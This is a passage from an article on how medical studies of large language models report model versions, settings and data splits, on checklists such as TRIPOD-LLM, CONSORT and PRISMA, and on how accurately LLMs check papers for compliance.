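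A better test would compare journals that began to require a checklist with similar journals that didn't, using submission dates. Comparing papers that attach a checklist with papers that don't would be easier but less convincing, because careful authors are more likely to attach one. For example, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 study of vegetarian and vegan diet advice, comes with a completed CHART checklist and reports its model identifiers, query dates and location. Its authors might have reported these details without the checklist.

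### Why the rates range from 28% to 97%

Other reviews give very different figures for how many papers identify the model version. *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, a conference poster by Hanauer, Chen and Zheng, covered 173 clinical papers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched PubMed titles and abstracts automatically. The table also includes 159 studies from journals in the top tenth of their clinical field by impact factor.

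| Papers | Text searched | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 radiology studies, to December 2024 | Full papers | An exact version | 27.6% |
| 173 clinical studies, to February 2024 | Full papers | A version number or a date of use | 58% |
| 159 studies in leading journals, to June 2024 | Full papers and supplements | A version | 96.9% |
| PubMed records from 2023 that name a model | Titles and abstracts | A version, access date, setting or equivalent | 38.4% |
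| The same for 2026 | Titles and abstracts | The same | 73.5% |

How a study defines a version probably matters most. A rate of 97% is hard to believe unless "GPT-4" counted as a version, whereas Suh and colleagues looked for an exact one. The poster shows how much the definition can change the rate within one set of papers. Of its 173 papers, 18% wrote just "ChatGPT", so about 82% gave at least a generation, such as 3.5 or 4, but 42% gave neither a version number nor a date.

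A study's medical field explains less of the gap. Eighteen of the 159 leading-journal studies were about radiology, and they did not differ significantly from the rest in how often they named a version. The leading-journal studies were also no better at reporting prompts, since 49.1% gave details of the exact wording, close to the 51.6% of radiology studies from before July 2024 that gave full prompts.

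Searching only abstracts can lower or raise the rate. It lowers the rate when a paper names the model snapshot only in its methods section. But it can also raise the rate, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept any one of several facts, so an abstract that gives a temperature and calls the model "ChatGPT" would pass.

The reviews agree better on other items. Few papers report settings. They appear in 16.7% of the radiology studies and 14% of the 96 GPT-4 papers in the poster. Konzmann and colleagues found that only 3 of 31 studies of cancer treatment meetings reported settings fully, although 23 gave enough detail about their prompts.

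Reporting on the independence of test data is just as poor. Of the 159 leading-journal studies, 21 (13.2%) reported whether the team had used any test data in training the model or developing prompts. Seventy-six used test data from the internet, but only 43 of those gave the web address, which a reader would need to start checking for contamination.

### What else could explain the rise since 2023

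Checklists may not explain all of the increase from 38.4% to 73.5%, because the models and the studies changed too. In the first quarter of 2023, one model family accounted for 72.0% of all mentions, and papers named five families. By the second quarter of 2026, the leading family accounted for 25.3%, and papers named 37 families. Authors who compare several models have to tell them apart, and comparative evaluations specified the model in 83.4% of cases. Many newer model names also include a number, so authors can supply a version just by copying the name.

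Some editors were asking for these details before any of the LLM checklists existed. In October 2023, nine months before the TRIPOD-LLM preprint, two editors of *JAMA Network Open* published guidance on reporting LLM studies. According to a summary by Massachusetts General Hospital, they said authors should specify the model version, because the model could change, and report adjustable settings such as temperature. Nobody can separate the effects of the guidance and the checklists from each other, or from the change in model names, without a comparison group of journals that had neither.

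Randomised trials specified the model version less often than any other empirical design. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 50.0% gave the version (95% confidence interval about 37% to 63%). Bin Tareaf and colleagues read only titles and abstracts, and the full papers may give the version, so they go too far in concluding that half of the randomised evidence can't be attributed to a definite model version. Trials also tend to test older models, many of which authors knew simply as "ChatGPT". Still, CONSORT-AI has asked for the version since 2020, so a published requirement has not been enough to get it into the abstract.

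### The longer record of CONSORT

CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials, was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trial reports against the 2010 version. Reports from 1966 to 1990 met 27.3% of the items. The share rose to 33.9% in the 1990s, about 45% in the 2000s and 57.0% from 2010 to 2024.

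The timing is consistent with an effect of CONSORT, but medical publishing also changed in other ways over those decades, and the study has no comparison group. Across all periods, 95.9% of reports gave the scientific background, but only 16.1% described how the team concealed which treatment the next patient would get, and 2.2% included where to find the protocol. Authors mostly supply what they would have written without a checklist. If LLM studies follow the same pattern, average compliance could rise while papers still omit how patients were split and how many runs were done.

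These percentages depend on the model's accuracy. Reviewers checked its decisions on 70 papers and found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. On 50 other trials with expert labels, it missed 23% of the items that were present. Srinivasan and colleagues then discarded its less confident decisions, which improved its accuracy. The true compliance rates may still be somewhat higher than they report.

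### What journals ask for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the general rules that many medical journals follow. The January 2026 edition of its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) leaves the use of reporting checklists to each journal, telling authors to find out whether a journal uses them and to send them with the manuscript if the journal requests them. ICMJE (2026) announced that the edition also added a section on AI in publishing, which is a different subject from how to report a test of a model.

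According to AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*, the submission system for *JAMA* and its sister journals asks all authors whether they used AI to create content. That question covers help with writing the paper. The article's list of what authors should report also includes adherence to a relevant reporting guideline "if followed", so authors who followed none can say nothing. In contrast, *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, from a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark, tells authors to follow the relevant guidelines for their study design.

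### Required fields and editors' checks

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that journals could fix the reporting of model versions by enforcing the existing rules at submission. For a few facts, that seems right. A submission form could refuse to go further until the author has entered:

- the model name as the API returned it, or as the screen showed it
- the first and last date of the runs for each model
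- the number of runs per question
- the number of patients in the whole dataset and in each of the training, tuning and test sets

Each field needs a "not available" option with space for a reason. Otherwise, authors who tested a chat product will make up a model snapshot to get past the form. Simple software could then check some of the entries and warn the author if "GPT-4o" has no date or if the patient counts add up to more than the total. The first version of the hypothetical admission-note study would have failed both checks.

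Somebody at the journal has to compare each checklist entry with the manuscript, because a completed form doesn't show that its entries are true. Leaving this to peer reviewers is risky. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted nine serious errors in trial manuscripts and reviewers found three on average. An editorial assistant given six facts to check, with a page number for each, would probably do better on those six and leave the reviewers free to judge the methods.

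### Automated checking

Tsybulnik and colleagues tested whether language models could check trial reports against the 2010 CONSORT checklist. They gave three chatbots the same instructions and the same 20 immunology trials from 2015 and 2016, and asked them to score each trial on the checklist's 37 parts. Each part earned one point if the paper reported it fully, half a point if partly and none if not.

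| Model | Mean compliance | Trials scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest means equals almost ten items per trial. A journal that required 90% would have accepted a quarter of these trials using one model and none using either of the others. The models also agreed only modestly on single items, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.49. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, and least on whether it explained why the trial ended.

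The problem was partly the scoring rule, which gave no points for an item that didn't apply. Srinivasan and colleagues had identified four CONSORT items about events that don't happen in many trials, such as a change to the methods after the start. If none of those four applied, even a perfectly reported trial could score at most 33 out of 37, or 89%, and would miss the 90% threshold.

No human scored the 20 trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. Each model also scored each paper only once, through a chat window, and the methods section gives no dates for the runs. Because OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, nobody can repeat the GPT-4o runs as they were done.

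In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) compared ten models' answers with human judgments of whether systematic reviews reported the items on PRISMA, the checklist for such reviews. On average, the models were right 45.2% of the time without the checklist in the prompt and about 79% of the time with it. The best model reached 82.8% with the checklist.

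Overall accuracy does not show the errors that matter to an editor. On 120 reviews, Qwen3-Max recognised 95.1% of the items present but only 49.3% of those missing. In 92 reviews, human raters found no account of how the authors had tabulated or displayed their results, but Qwen3-Max marked this item as present in all of them. GPT-5, tested on ten reviews, had the opposite tendency, recognising 77.2% of the items present and 85.7% of those missing.

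At those rates, for a paper that reports 28 of 41 items (the median for the main text in this dataset), Qwen3-Max would catch about 6 of the 13 missing items and raise one false alarm. GPT-5 would catch 11 and raise about six false alarms. GPT-5 is the better choice for an editor, who can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the page, because nobody will look for a missing item that the software has wrongly marked as reported. A check with the most expensive model cost about $0.60, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

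Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 study of trials of AI interventions, examined disagreements between models and human raters and found that the humans had made some of the mistakes. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an older study in which two trained reviewers reached kappas of only 0.53 and 0.54 on the harder CONSORT items.

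For now, a journal could use a model to look for missing facts, but not to produce a compliance score or reject a paper. The model should quote the sentence that satisfies each checklist item, so an editor can check the match in seconds. The journal should test the model on papers that people have already checked before relying on it. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### What a completed checklist cannot show

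Citing a checklist doesn't guarantee that the authors followed it. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review, found eight studies, one of which cited TRIPOD-LLM. That study reported only part of its prompts and, unlike two of the others, did not give its model settings. A tick beside "prompts" would have looked the same whether the paper printed all of them or one example. Journals should therefore ask for the page number and sentence that support each tick, and check them.

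The more serious limit is that authors can report a bad study completely. For example, a team may state openly that it split its notes at random. A checklist may even do harm if editors take the completed form as a sign of quality.

The usual reply is that disclosure lets other people find faults. Katz and colleagues reported how many patients overlapped, so readers can work out that the overlap hardly mattered. The capsule-endoscopy studies did not report this, so readers can't tell which of their results to discard.

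The reply is right, but it depends on somebody reading what authors disclose. Van de Mortel and van Wingen found the suspected leaks in the depression-treatment studies only after another team had pooled the results and published an inflated estimate. An editor who had asked each study's authors which participants they used to select features could have caught the problem before publication.
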